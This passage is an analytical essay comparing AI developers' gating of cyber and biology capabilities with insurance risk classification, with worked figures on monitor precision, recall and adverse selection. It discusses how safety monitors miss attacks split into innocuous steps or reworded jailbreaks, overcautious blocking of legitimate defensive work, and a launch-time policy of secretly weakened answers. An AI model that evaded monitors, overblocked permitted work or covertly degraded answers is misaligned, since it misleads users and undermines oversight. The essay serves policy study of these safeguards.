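Actuaries reply that nobody can predict anything about an individual without relying on groups. Height is a poor comparison, because an employer can measure an applicant's height but not how long a particular woman will live. The Court conceded that the Department couldn't know which women would die early. Even a driver's own record, which looks like purely individual evidence, matters only because other drivers with similar records went on to crash more or less often than average. Frederick Schauer argues at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that what people call individual assessment usually rests on generalisations too.

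This reply is a good objection to the broad principle that nobody should ever judge a person by a group, since that would rule out prediction altogether, but not to the ruling in Manhart, which forbade only grouping by sex. A society can forbid some groupings and accept the loss of accuracy, which in Los Angeles came to about $2.47 on every $100 a man paid.

A developer cannot measure an applicant's intention to attack, which makes it more like longevity than height. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, 18 of the 50,008 people without a professional certificate are attackers, compared with two of the 49,992 who have one. The first group is nine times as risky, but 99.96% of its members are harmless. A developer that admits only certificate holders turns away thousands of people for each attacker it stops. It also cannot compromise as a pension fund can, by charging everyone slightly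 more.

The objection does not apply to some of the evidence that developers ask for. When a hospital signs a contract asking a firm to attack its systems, the firm is more likely to have an honest purpose, but it also has the hospital's permission, without which the test would be a crime. A developer that asks for the contract is therefore assessing this particular applicant and job. A developer that requires a firm to have existed for a year is relying on the average behaviour of new firms, and an honest founder can only wait to meet the requirement.

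### Risks that a group should share

The Department also argued that without the surcharge its male employees would subsidise the women. The Court answered that better risks always subsidise poorer ones in a group scheme. Unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones, for example. Employers also commonly insure "the flabby and the fit" on the same terms, and the Court said that "nothing more than habit" made that subsidy seem fairer than one from men to women.

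The argument from solidarity is that a group should share some risks, and someone has to choose which. Statistics can show how large a difference in risk is, but not whether to charge people for it. The Department, for example, collected equal contributions from men and women for its death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer. By its own standard of fairness, women were overpaying. It adjusted for sex when that raised women's contributions, but not when it would have lowered them.

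During the AIDS epidemic, American insurers tested applicants for HIV and turned away those who had it, a practice they defended as actuarially fair. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990), the philosopher Norman Daniels distinguishes actuarial fairness from moral fairness. He argues that insurers can infer one from the other only by assuming that healthy people are entitled to profit from their good health, which is the point in dispute. He also argues that a just society has to secure health care for people at high risk too, because health care protects people's chance to take part in ordinary life.

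The legal scholar Jonathan Simon was more concerned with how classification affects politics. In *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (1988), he argues that people in the same actuarial group seldom act together against the way an institution treats them, because the group is only a position in a statistical distribution and means little to them. People who share a religion or a trade know that they do, and they can organise.

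*Melting Contestation* (2023), by Laurence Barry and Arthur Charpentier, compares older disputes over insurance with those over machine learning. People used to contest three kinds of classification: those based on stereotypes, those that used a correlation without a cause, and those that reflected a real cause from which society had decided to protect people. A visible group had to start each dispute. But when an algorithm gives everyone a personal price, customers may never find out that others like them are paying more. Barry and Charpentier doubt that mathematical tests of fairness can make up for this, since whoever runs the test must already know which groups to protect.

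AI developers' published rules are easier to contest than their hidden ones. Small security firms can read that Anthropic asks for two certified testers and a year-old business registration, and complain together that the rule favours established competitors. People whose accounts cross an undisclosed threshold at OpenAI have no way to find one another. The researcher who received an unexplained second warning could describe his own case, but he couldn't tell whether everyone who builds attack tools was treated as harshly.

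The best reply to the solidarity argument is that sharing has to be compulsory, or nearly so, because otherwise adverse selection undoes it. The Court saw no sign of adverse selection in the Los Angeles pension plan, and thought this was because employees could leave the plan only by leaving their jobs. Daniels accepts much of this reply, and places the duty to people with HIV on society as a whole, since a single insurer that covered them all could be ruined.

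His argument also depends on how much people need a capability. Most people lose very little if a model won't write exploits for them. Someone who runs the computers of a small hospital under attack has a much stronger claim to that help, and may be less able than a large company to prove it.

### Equal access or equal restriction

In insurance, solidarity means everyone pays into one fund on similar terms. For a gated capability, it could mean either giving everyone access or giving no one access.

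Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for giving the public access to AI cyber capabilities, so that defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before they release it. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack. They also have more to gain from the new tools, because skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation by older methods. Saxe adds that attackers can adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which are only months behind the best closed ones. A determined attacker therefore has little reason to use a closed model that its developer monitors, so keeping the best closed models from the public would mostly hurt defenders.

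The argument depends on how quickly defenders act. A flaw that a model finds is dangerous until someone writes a patch and every affected organisation installs it, and hospitals can take months to install one. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) thinks that an unrestricted model able to write working exploits would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review their code. Saxe's proposal also covers only cybersecurity. In biology, a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe that no later patch would undo.

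Equal access would not end the sorting of users either. Saxe wants developers to monitor for abuse and respond quickly, so they would still judge people, but by their conduct after they get access. Judging conduct answers the objection about averages better than vetting does, because users start with equal standing and lose it only for what they do. However, it also lets an attacker's first attempt through.

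The United States briefly tried something close to restricting all users equally. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the Trump administration moved to restrict access to both, and Anthropic suspended them. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Anthropic later restored access to both models.

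Restricting a capability for everyone affects some people more than others. People who never wanted it lose nothing, while defenders lose a tool and attackers who have another model keep the capability. A restriction on everyone makes the most sense when misuse could be catastrophic and the developer can't reliably tell applicants apart. Anthropic gave roughly that justification for Fable 5's first biology safeguards, which applied to all of the model's users.

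### Judging the request: Claude Fable 5

A third group of critics wants developers to base restrictions on what people ask for rather than on who they are. A professor and a teenager who asked the same question would be treated the same way. Nobody would need a certificate, an employer or a passport, and developers would have no reason to keep a permanent file on each user.

Fable 5 came close to this when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. Classifiers checked every request. If one flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology or chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considered this *fallback* far better than a refusal, since Opus could still help with most honest work. A small group of vetted organisations got Mythos 5 instead, but the rules were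 the same for everyone using Fable.

Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. If security professionals accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5%. Independent testers found that rates varied widely. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* has a chart showing that one test, ProgramBench, triggered fallback 100% of the time.

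Security professionals complained within a day. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Anthropic restricted biology even more strictly, deliberately blocking almost all of it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users' sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks.

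After restoring the model, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
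| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks in error |

The blocks in the last two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier makes mistakes near the boundary between safe and dangerous requests, so the company set the threshold for blocking well on the safe side, where a mistake is more likely to stop a harmless request than to let a harmful one through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

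A better classifier can work with a smaller margin, and Anthropic's classifiers improved. In August 2026 the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85% after rewriting the rules it uses to train the classifier. With Fable 5.1, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic had decided to let everyone search for vulnerabilities. Many of the early complaints were therefore about a crude version of request-based control that the company had released in a hurry. It says waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

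The problem in the second row of the table is harder to fix, because no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell two identical requests apart. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected to keep blocking such requests until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker model. As the classifiers improve, a growing share of the requests they still block can be judged only by knowing about the user.

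Judging requests also protects privacy less than its supporters might hope. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic kept all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, to catch attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It has since offered large customers a system in which they store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations as well as what the user types. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a fallback.

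Under one restriction at the launch, people who asked for help with certain kinds of advanced AI development got deliberately weakened answers and weren't told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). These requests now produce a visible fallback. The secrecy was a problem even at that small scale, because someone who knows about a block can rephrase the question or use another tool, whereas someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it.

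### Showing a passport to use a general tool

An identity check is more intrusive for a chatbot than for a specialised product, because people use the same chatbot for homework, medical worries and political questions. When Anthropic began asking some users for government ID, several worried that the company would store the data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. A check also connects a legal name to an account that may contain years of private conversations, and if that link leaks, the user can't change their face as they would a password.

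Anthropic answers that responsible use of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". It says it uses verification data only to confirm identity, not to train models, and it asks for ID in only a few situations.

How well this answers the objection depends on which situations those are. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* accepts strong checks for high-risk transactions, as in banking and health care, but calls them unnecessary when a sports fan wants a summary of a team's strategy. Web search engines don't ask for ID, after all. Forrester expected some users to move to services without checks, and noted that Anthropic hadn't specified its "few use cases". A developer has a much better answer if, as Wybitul proposes, it asks for ID only when someone wants a gated capability instead of at sign-up, because most people would never be asked.

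A developer could also learn less about the people it does check. An outside body might confirm that an applicant holds a valid biosafety certificate without passing on the applicant's name. This would protect honest users but somewhat weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want from identity checks. To restore it, the outside body would have to keep the name and reveal it after serious misuse. A file on the user would then still exist, but the company that has the conversations wouldn't hold it.

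### Guarding the physical steps

Other critics would focus on blocking the later steps needed to turn a model's answer into harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in filters for incoming email.

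In biology, the obvious place to check requests is DNA synthesis, since making a virus designed on a computer usually means ordering DNA from a specialist company. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens before filling them. This check works whether the design came from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, and it doesn't affect the far larger number of people who only ask questions.

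But the synthesis companies sort people too. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so members of the consortium check the customer as well as the sequence. Guarding the physical step therefore means vetting fewer people, who already have to give a name and a delivery address, and this is a real gain for privacy. However, some suppliers are outside the consortium, and sequence screening has the same weakness with novel designs that Feldman and colleagues describe. These gaps are a reason to keep some control over the model as well, at least for the most dangerous biological work.

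Cyberattacks have no comparable step, because an exploit is code that an attacker can send anywhere in seconds. The nearest equivalent is to harden the software. A patch protects against every attacker, whichever model they use, and nobody has to prove who they are to benefit from it. O'Shei accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber gives large vendors a useful head start, but points out that their products depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. The independent maintainers of those projects may never qualify for the strongest models, but they still have to deal with the flaws that other people find with their models.

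## Whether a score can find rare malicious users

Vetting applicants and monitoring accounts both depend on tests that separate attackers from everyone else. Because attackers are rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate test are harmless.

Suppose a developer has one million users, ten of them malicious. The *base rate*, the share of users with the trait the developer is looking for, is 1 in 100,000. A risk score flags nine of the ten, so its *recall* is 90%. It also flags 1% of the harmless users, so its *false positive rate* is 1%.

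| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The score's *precision* is the share of flagged users who are malicious. Here it is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%. A developer that banned every flagged user would ban about 1,100 harmless people for each malicious user. The score's 99% accuracy across all users means little, because a score that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate.

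The calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 90% / 1% = 90. Before scoring, the odds that a given user is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. A flag is strong evidence, but multiplying those odds by 90 only raises them to about 1 to 1,100, so a flagged user is still almost certainly harmless. For a flagged user to be as likely malicious as harmless, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000. At 90% recall, the score could flag only about nine of every million harmless users.

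A developer can improve the odds that a flagged user is an attacker by scoring only people who ask for a gated capability. Suppose only 10,000 of the million users ever ask for help with exploits, and all ten attackers are among them. The odds are then about 1 to 1,000 before a flag and about 1 to 11 after one. But many of those 10,000 are security professionals whose work looks like an attack, so the score will probably flag a larger share of them by mistake. At a false positive rate of 20%, the odds after a flag are only about 1 to 220.

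A second check would also help if it made different mistakes. Such a test, with the same error rates as the first, would narrow the 10,009 flagged users to about eight attackers and 100 harmless people. A reviewer who reads the same conversations and finds the same things suspicious would clear far fewer of the harmless people.

### When to refuse everyone by default

Low precision is an argument against refusing flagged users only if wrongful refusals cost enough compared with the attacks they prevent. A simple decision rule makes the comparison. Let p be the probability that a user is malicious, B the benefit of giving a harmless user access, and H the harm that a malicious user would do with it. Admitting the user gains (1 − p) × B on average and loses p × H, while refusing gains and loses nothing. The developer should therefore refuse when

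p > B / (B + H).

If B is $1,000 and H is $1 billion, the threshold is about one in a million. The average user in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, which is ten times the threshold. Admitting all million users would produce just under $1 billion of benefit and $10 billion of harm. A developer that accepts these figures should refuse everyone by default, however imprecise its score is, and then use evidence to decide whom to admit.

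The evidence has to be at least ten times as common among harmless users as among malicious ones. A clean result from the score falls just short, because the score clears 99% of harmless users and 10% of malicious ones, a ratio of 9.9. A cleared user has about a 1 in 990,000 chance of being malicious. A professional certificate like the one in the earlier example, held by half of the honest applicants and a tenth of the attackers, has a ratio of only five. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone with both has about a 1 in 5 million chance of being malicious, well below the threshold.

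All of this depends on the guess for H. With B fixed at $1,000, the same score leads to very different policies:

| Harm from a malicious user (H) | Refuse if the probability exceeds | No test (1 in 100,000) | Flagged (1 in 1,100) | Cleared (1 in 990,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| $300 million | 1 in 300,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Admit |
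| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The developer should admit everyone at $1 million and refuse everyone at $1 billion, whatever their scores, though both results are close.

Plausible estimates of H could span this whole range. H is an average over all malicious users, and many of them will fail or attempt only something small. If one in 100 would cause $1 billion of damage and the rest none, H is $10 million. H should also exclude damage that the attacker could have done as easily with another model. B is uncertain too, since someone who patches widely used software may create far more than $1,000 of benefit. The base rate is also a guess, and doubling it has almost the same effect as doubling H.

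OpenAI has used both defaults. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, any logged-in user could use its advanced cyber capabilities, subject to monitoring. Only people who often used the riskier capabilities had to verify their identity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still judged broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities to be "currently a net positive" because defenders gained more than attackers, but it gave no figures for either side. It also blocked large-scale automated vulnerability research and the development of chained exploits for anyone outside its access programme. By September, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's proof-of-concept exploit tasks under ordinary safeguards.

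A developer could also have someone review flagged accounts when the flag is too weak to justify a ban. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,009 flagged accounts would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. That is about 185 hours of wages per attacker, which is cheap if each would otherwise do even $1 million of damage. But the reviewer must be able to recognise the attackers, and nine are easy to miss among 10,000 similar-looking accounts.

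### The error rates OpenAI has published

The GPT-5.3-Codex card includes error rates for the monitor that screens the model's cybersecurity traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts it by risk. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning model on telling harmful and high-risk dual-use content apart from everything else:

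| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts, and about three-quarters of the responses it flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI prioritized recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work.

OpenAI filled the test with hard cases, so these rates are not those of ordinary traffic. Some cases were jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model or its safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Others were on the border between low and high risk. Requests in ordinary traffic are mostly easier to judge, which should raise precision, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which lowers it.

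An outsider also can't work out the false positive rate, because OpenAI doesn't give the share of test prompts that were dangerous. The published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 15% of the prompts that weren't dangerous if one prompt in ten was dangerous, and about 44% if one in four was.

The figures also describe messages rather than people. If a penetration tester with a signed contract asks for a complex exploit, flagging the request counts as a correct detection because the request is high-risk. To estimate how many flagged users are malicious, a developer would also need to know how many of the people who send such requests mean harm.

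A monitor's errors on single messages add up over an account's lifetime. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a person who sends 100 messages a year has a 1% chance of getting at least one flag that year, and a person who sends 10,000 has a 63% chance. A developer that counts flags without adjusting for how many messages each person sends will rank the honest customers who use the service most among its most suspicious.

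OpenAI's own list of remaining risks begins with the monitor's limited precision. False positives add to the work of automated and human review, and OpenAI warns that the resulting "needle-in-a-haystack" problem can delay the detection of real attackers. A monitor set to catch more can therefore end up catching some of them later. OpenAI also expects experts to disagree about borderline cases even when they share a set of definitions, so part of the monitor's measured error may be disagreement over the right answer. The list has four more risks:

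- Malicious users may get trusted access despite the vetting.
- The identity checks may fail, or a banned user may return under a new identity.
- An attacker may split a campaign into steps that each look low-risk, which OpenAI calls under-studied.
- Someone may discover a jailbreak that works on many different requests.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the monitor's recall but not its precision, again on difficult cases:

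| | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover both stages of the monitor together, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They suggest that a repeated check can add little. The monitor missed about 25% of dangerous cybersecurity prompts and 20% of dangerous responses. If those misses were unrelated, and a flag on either message counted as a catch, it should have missed about 5% of cases overall. It missed 19%, so when the same monitor checks both messages, an attack that looks harmless in the prompt evidently tends to look harmless in the response too.

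OpenAI describes the reasoning model in GPT-6 Astra's monitor as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5. An outside test of Astra's biology safeguards is more informative, because it measured both how often Astra allowed requests it should have refused and how often it refused benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test with requests it had labelled in advance. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests labelled for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

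A refusal by Astra is therefore weaker evidence that a request was dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of about 18 compared with 66 for Sol. In 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, Astra would stop one or two more dangerous requests than Sol and refuse about 3,700 more benign ones. That is roughly 2,200 extra wrongful refusals for each extra dangerous request stopped. The change is worthwhile if a dangerous answer does more than 2,200 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is easy to believe about help with a pandemic pathogen, but not about answers to most toxicology questions.

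### Known flagging errors

Published error rates come from tests in which the software works as intended. Developers also make mistakes in running it.

When OpenAI launched trusted access in February 2026, it warned that people doing security-related work might be affected while it calibrated its policies and classifiers. Within days, subscribers to Codex, its coding tool, suspected that an older model was answering their requests. *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 answers a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. A later commenter reported that the problem came back even after identity verification. Some developers blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse. OpenAI appeared to have fixed that bug.

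The people affected had to work out for themselves what had happened. OpenAI planned to notify users when its security checks had rerouted them, according to a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum. Users can't report an error they can't see, so the developer loses its easiest source of information about false positives.

The Daybreak Blue verification process had a different kind of fault, which was in the evidence about users rather than in a judgment of their behaviour. OpenAI admitted that "this was our error", but it does not guarantee that the users it asked to reapply will regain access. Some may therefore lose approval without having done anything differently, and no figure for a monitor's recall or precision would include them.

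A single change can also raise the false positive rate for everyone at once. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for Guardian, which automatically reviews the coding agent's actions. *Guardian false positive crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Guardian began to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft and ordinary software publishing as a supply-chain attack. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. Guardian reviews actions and does not score users, but an account-level monitor that relies on written instructions could fail in the same way. If that monitor's flags counted as strikes, an error lasting four days could leave many honest users with a record.

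Individual complaints are harder to weigh. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, the subscriber horiyuko157 reports getting a warning after using Codex only to build ordinary web pages and a web page editor. A forum reply suggested that some development work can resemble misuse and that an appeal might not reveal what triggered the warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the report is accurate or how many similar users never complained.

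There is better evidence that defenders as a group often run into the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had met high refusal rates across the leading models. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". A low average rate across all users can hide a high rate among defenders, as with the fallbacks in Fable 5. Error rates may also differ between other groups, such as users in different countries.

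### What insurers can check against outcomes

An insurer also misjudges many individuals, but it learns from claims whether its risk classes are right on average. Actuaries have rules for how many claims they need before they trust the results, and by those rules developers have very little data.

The credibility formula Z = n / (n + k) works for groups as well as for single drivers. An insurer that starts covering taxi drivers may at first charge them close to the average for all drivers, then rely more on the taxi drivers' own claims as they come in.

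An actuary calculates k as the ratio of two variances estimated from past claims, one due to luck and the other due to true differences between customers. A developer could do the same for flagged requests, which are plentiful. But no catastrophes are on record, so both estimates would be zero and k would be undefined.

An older rule says how many claims a group needs before an insurer can ignore the wider average altogether. The traditional answer is 1,082. It comes from asking for a 90% chance that the number of claims in the data falls within 5% of the true average. When claims are independent and fairly rare, their number typically varies by about the square root of its average, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 times that amount. The insurer therefore needs

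1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, so n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

If a group has fewer than 1,082 claims, its own record gets a weight of √(n / 1,082), where n is the number of claims. The town has 80 crashes a year, so its record gets a weight of about 27% after one year and full weight after 13 or 14. The 90% and the 5% are conventions, and an insurer could reasonably choose others. But a developer that saw one catastrophe a year would need more than a thousand years of data to meet the standard, and by then the models and the attackers would have changed.

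If a million users go a year without causing a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. If each catastrophe did $1 billion of harm, that rate would mean $3,000 of expected harm per user, three times the $1,000 benefit in the earlier example. So the developer still wouldn't know whether the benefit of admitting its average user outweighed the expected harm.

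Insurers do cover some disasters that are too rare for past losses to give a reliable average, such as the worst hurricanes. They simulate storms using physics and past weather, and can check parts of the simulation against the many smaller storms on record. A developer could try to learn about catastrophic misuse from minor misuse, but the two may have little in common. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex separates sustained, well-organised campaigns of espionage or disruption from everyday abuse such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. If different people carry out these two kinds of attack, a score that is good at finding phishers may be poor at finding the more dangerous group. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can also change their behaviour to avoid a high score.

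Developers lack data on outcomes, so they fit their monitors to substitutes. In OpenAI's tests, experts decided whether a prompt or response fell into a forbidden category, and recall was the share of forbidden cases that the monitor found. That target suits a content filter, but it is less suited to predicting who will cause a disaster. In its own threat model, OpenAI holds that the gravest cyber risks are best assessed as whole campaigns rather than single actions. A monitor that judges single messages could miss a patient attacker who never sends one that an expert would label dangerous, and could flag a professional tester who sends dozens of such messages a day.

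The test cases are also incomplete. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that it can imagine but hasn't seen. The test can't include an attacker nobody has noticed who uses a method nobody has thought of, so recall may be higher on the test than in real use.

Recall would be hard to measure precisely even with real attackers to count. If a developer had identified ten attackers by other means and its score had flagged nine of them, it could conclude only that the true recall was probably between 55% and almost 100%. False positives are much easier to measure. When malicious users are as rare as in the example, nearly everyone the score flags is harmless, so the developer can count the flagged users, and their share of all users is almost exactly the false positive rate.

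## Whether gating drives away honest users and attracts dangerous ones

Checks also change who applies. Someone who wants help with a single bug may give up on a form that requires a passport and a client contract, while a criminal expecting a large ransom will fill it in. Economists have a theory of when good customers leave and bad ones stay, which they have tested mainly on insurance.

### How customers reveal their risk

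George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explained the problem in the used-car market. Sellers know whether their car is sound and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

The same thing can happen in the town of 1,000 drivers when the insurer charges everyone $800. Suppose each driver has $20,000 and is as risk-averse as economists often assume (logarithmic utility). A careful driver, whose expected loss is $500, would pay up to $681 for full cover. At $800 the careful drivers go uninsured, even if no rival offers them a better price, and the insurer has to charge the remaining reckless ones $2,000. With many kinds of driver, this happens in stages, and the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the usual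 name for the process, the death spiral.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that an insurer that can't tell its customers apart can get them to sort themselves by offering two policies. One covers the whole loss at the reckless driver's rate of $2,000. The other charges the careful driver's rate but covers only part of the loss. In the town, the second policy can cover about 22% of a crash, for $109. If it covered any more, reckless drivers would buy it too. With that limit, reckless drivers prefer full cover and careful drivers prefer partial cover, so the insurer can infer each driver's risk from the policy they buy.

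This arrangement leaves careful drivers to cover about $7,800 of any $10,000 crash themselves. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes the same disadvantage for low-risk firms, which get only partial cover against cyberattacks. Cyber insurers respond by assessing applicants' risk in detail, much as AI developers ask for certificates and contracts.

### Verification as a price

A check can sort applicants before anyone reads their documents, because going through it takes time and money and means giving up privacy. This separates honest users from malicious ones only if honest users find access worth the burden and malicious users don't.

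A fee alone can't screen out attackers, because it would put off researchers long before it put off attackers. Offering a menu of policies, as insurers do, doesn't help either. The people at highest risk get the fullest coverage and pay for it, whereas a developer wants attackers to get nothing.

The check therefore has to cost attackers more than it costs everyone else. Putting a name on file does that for some of them:

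| Applicant | Value of access | Cost of passing the check | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional researcher | $1,000 | $200 of time | Yes |
| Occasional user | $150 | $200 of time | No |
| Attacker who fears prosecution | $100,000 | $200 of time, plus a 10% chance of a punishment they would pay $2 million to avoid | No |
| Well-funded attacker beyond the reach of the police | $100,000 | $20,000 for a borrowed identity | Yes |

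The third applicant faces an expected cost of $200,200 and doesn't apply, while the fourth makes a net gain of $80,000. Asking for five times as much paperwork would drive out the researcher but barely affect this attacker, who would be deterred only if false evidence became much more expensive.

Conditions that apply during use can separate honest users from dangerous ones better than an entrance fee. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* proposes a separate biology service that requires a passport and costs perhaps five times the normal rate. The higher price is meant to keep casual users on the ordinary model and pay for experts to audit the most suspicious queries, not to stop terrorists. The deterrent is that an attack would take many queries, each of which risks detection. If it takes 100, and monitoring catches each one with a probability of 5%, the chance of catching the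 attacker is 99.4%. If auditors read 0.1% of all queries, an honest biologist who sent 100 would have about a 10% chance of having one read, and would lose some privacy but keep access to the service.

That calculation assumes that each query has a separate chance of being detected. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that a monitor's misses do cluster this way.

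A developer could also let users choose between a stronger model with data retention and a weaker one with more privacy. Attackers have more to fear from records, so they should find the stronger model less attractive. But a penetration tester whose client forbids sharing its data will also end up with the weaker model, like the careful driver who ends up with partial cover.

### Ten thousand honest applicants and ten attackers

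Suppose 10,000 honest people and ten malicious ones want a capability, and a new check deters half of the honest people and one of the malicious ones.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 10 | 9 |
| Malicious share | 0.10% | 0.18% |

An insurer would consider this a bad result because the average customer has become almost twice as risky. But there is one fewer attacker, so total harm falls by a tenth if all ten attackers would have done the same damage.

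Honest users bear the loss from a risk check. Suppose 10,000 of them place values on access that range evenly from nothing to $2,000, and the check costs each of them $1,000 in time and trouble, so half give up. The 5,000 who leave lose an average of $500 each, or $2.5 million in total. The 5,000 who stay lose $1,000 each, or $5 million. A developer that counted only the people who dropped out would miss two-thirds of the cost. The check is worthwhile only if the attacker it deters would have done more than $7.5 million of damage. That threshold is higher if the people who left would have patched software that others rely on.

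A developer that relies on the malicious share can also tighten its checks too far. A second check with the same effect would leave 2,500 honest applicants and about eight attackers, a share of 0.32%. Each added check makes the remaining applicants look more dangerous, which seems to justify another. This is the closest equivalent to the death spiral in access programmes, but a developer can stop adding checks at any point, whereas an insurer that keeps its price too low goes bankrupt.

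In this example, the check cannot increase the number of attackers. However, if the developer previously refused everyone, opening a tier can attract attackers by giving them something to apply for. Whether gating attracts dangerous people therefore depends on the access policy it replaces.

### What insurance studies found

The standard test for adverse selection compares customers who look identical to the insurer and asks whether those who chose more cover went on to have more losses. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, write it as a regression:

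risk = α + β × coverage + γ × (everything the insurer can see) + error.

The theory of adverse selection predicts a positive β. A positive β could also arise because full cover makes people less careful, so it doesn't prove the theory. But economists have generally taken the absence of any correlation as evidence against adverse selection.

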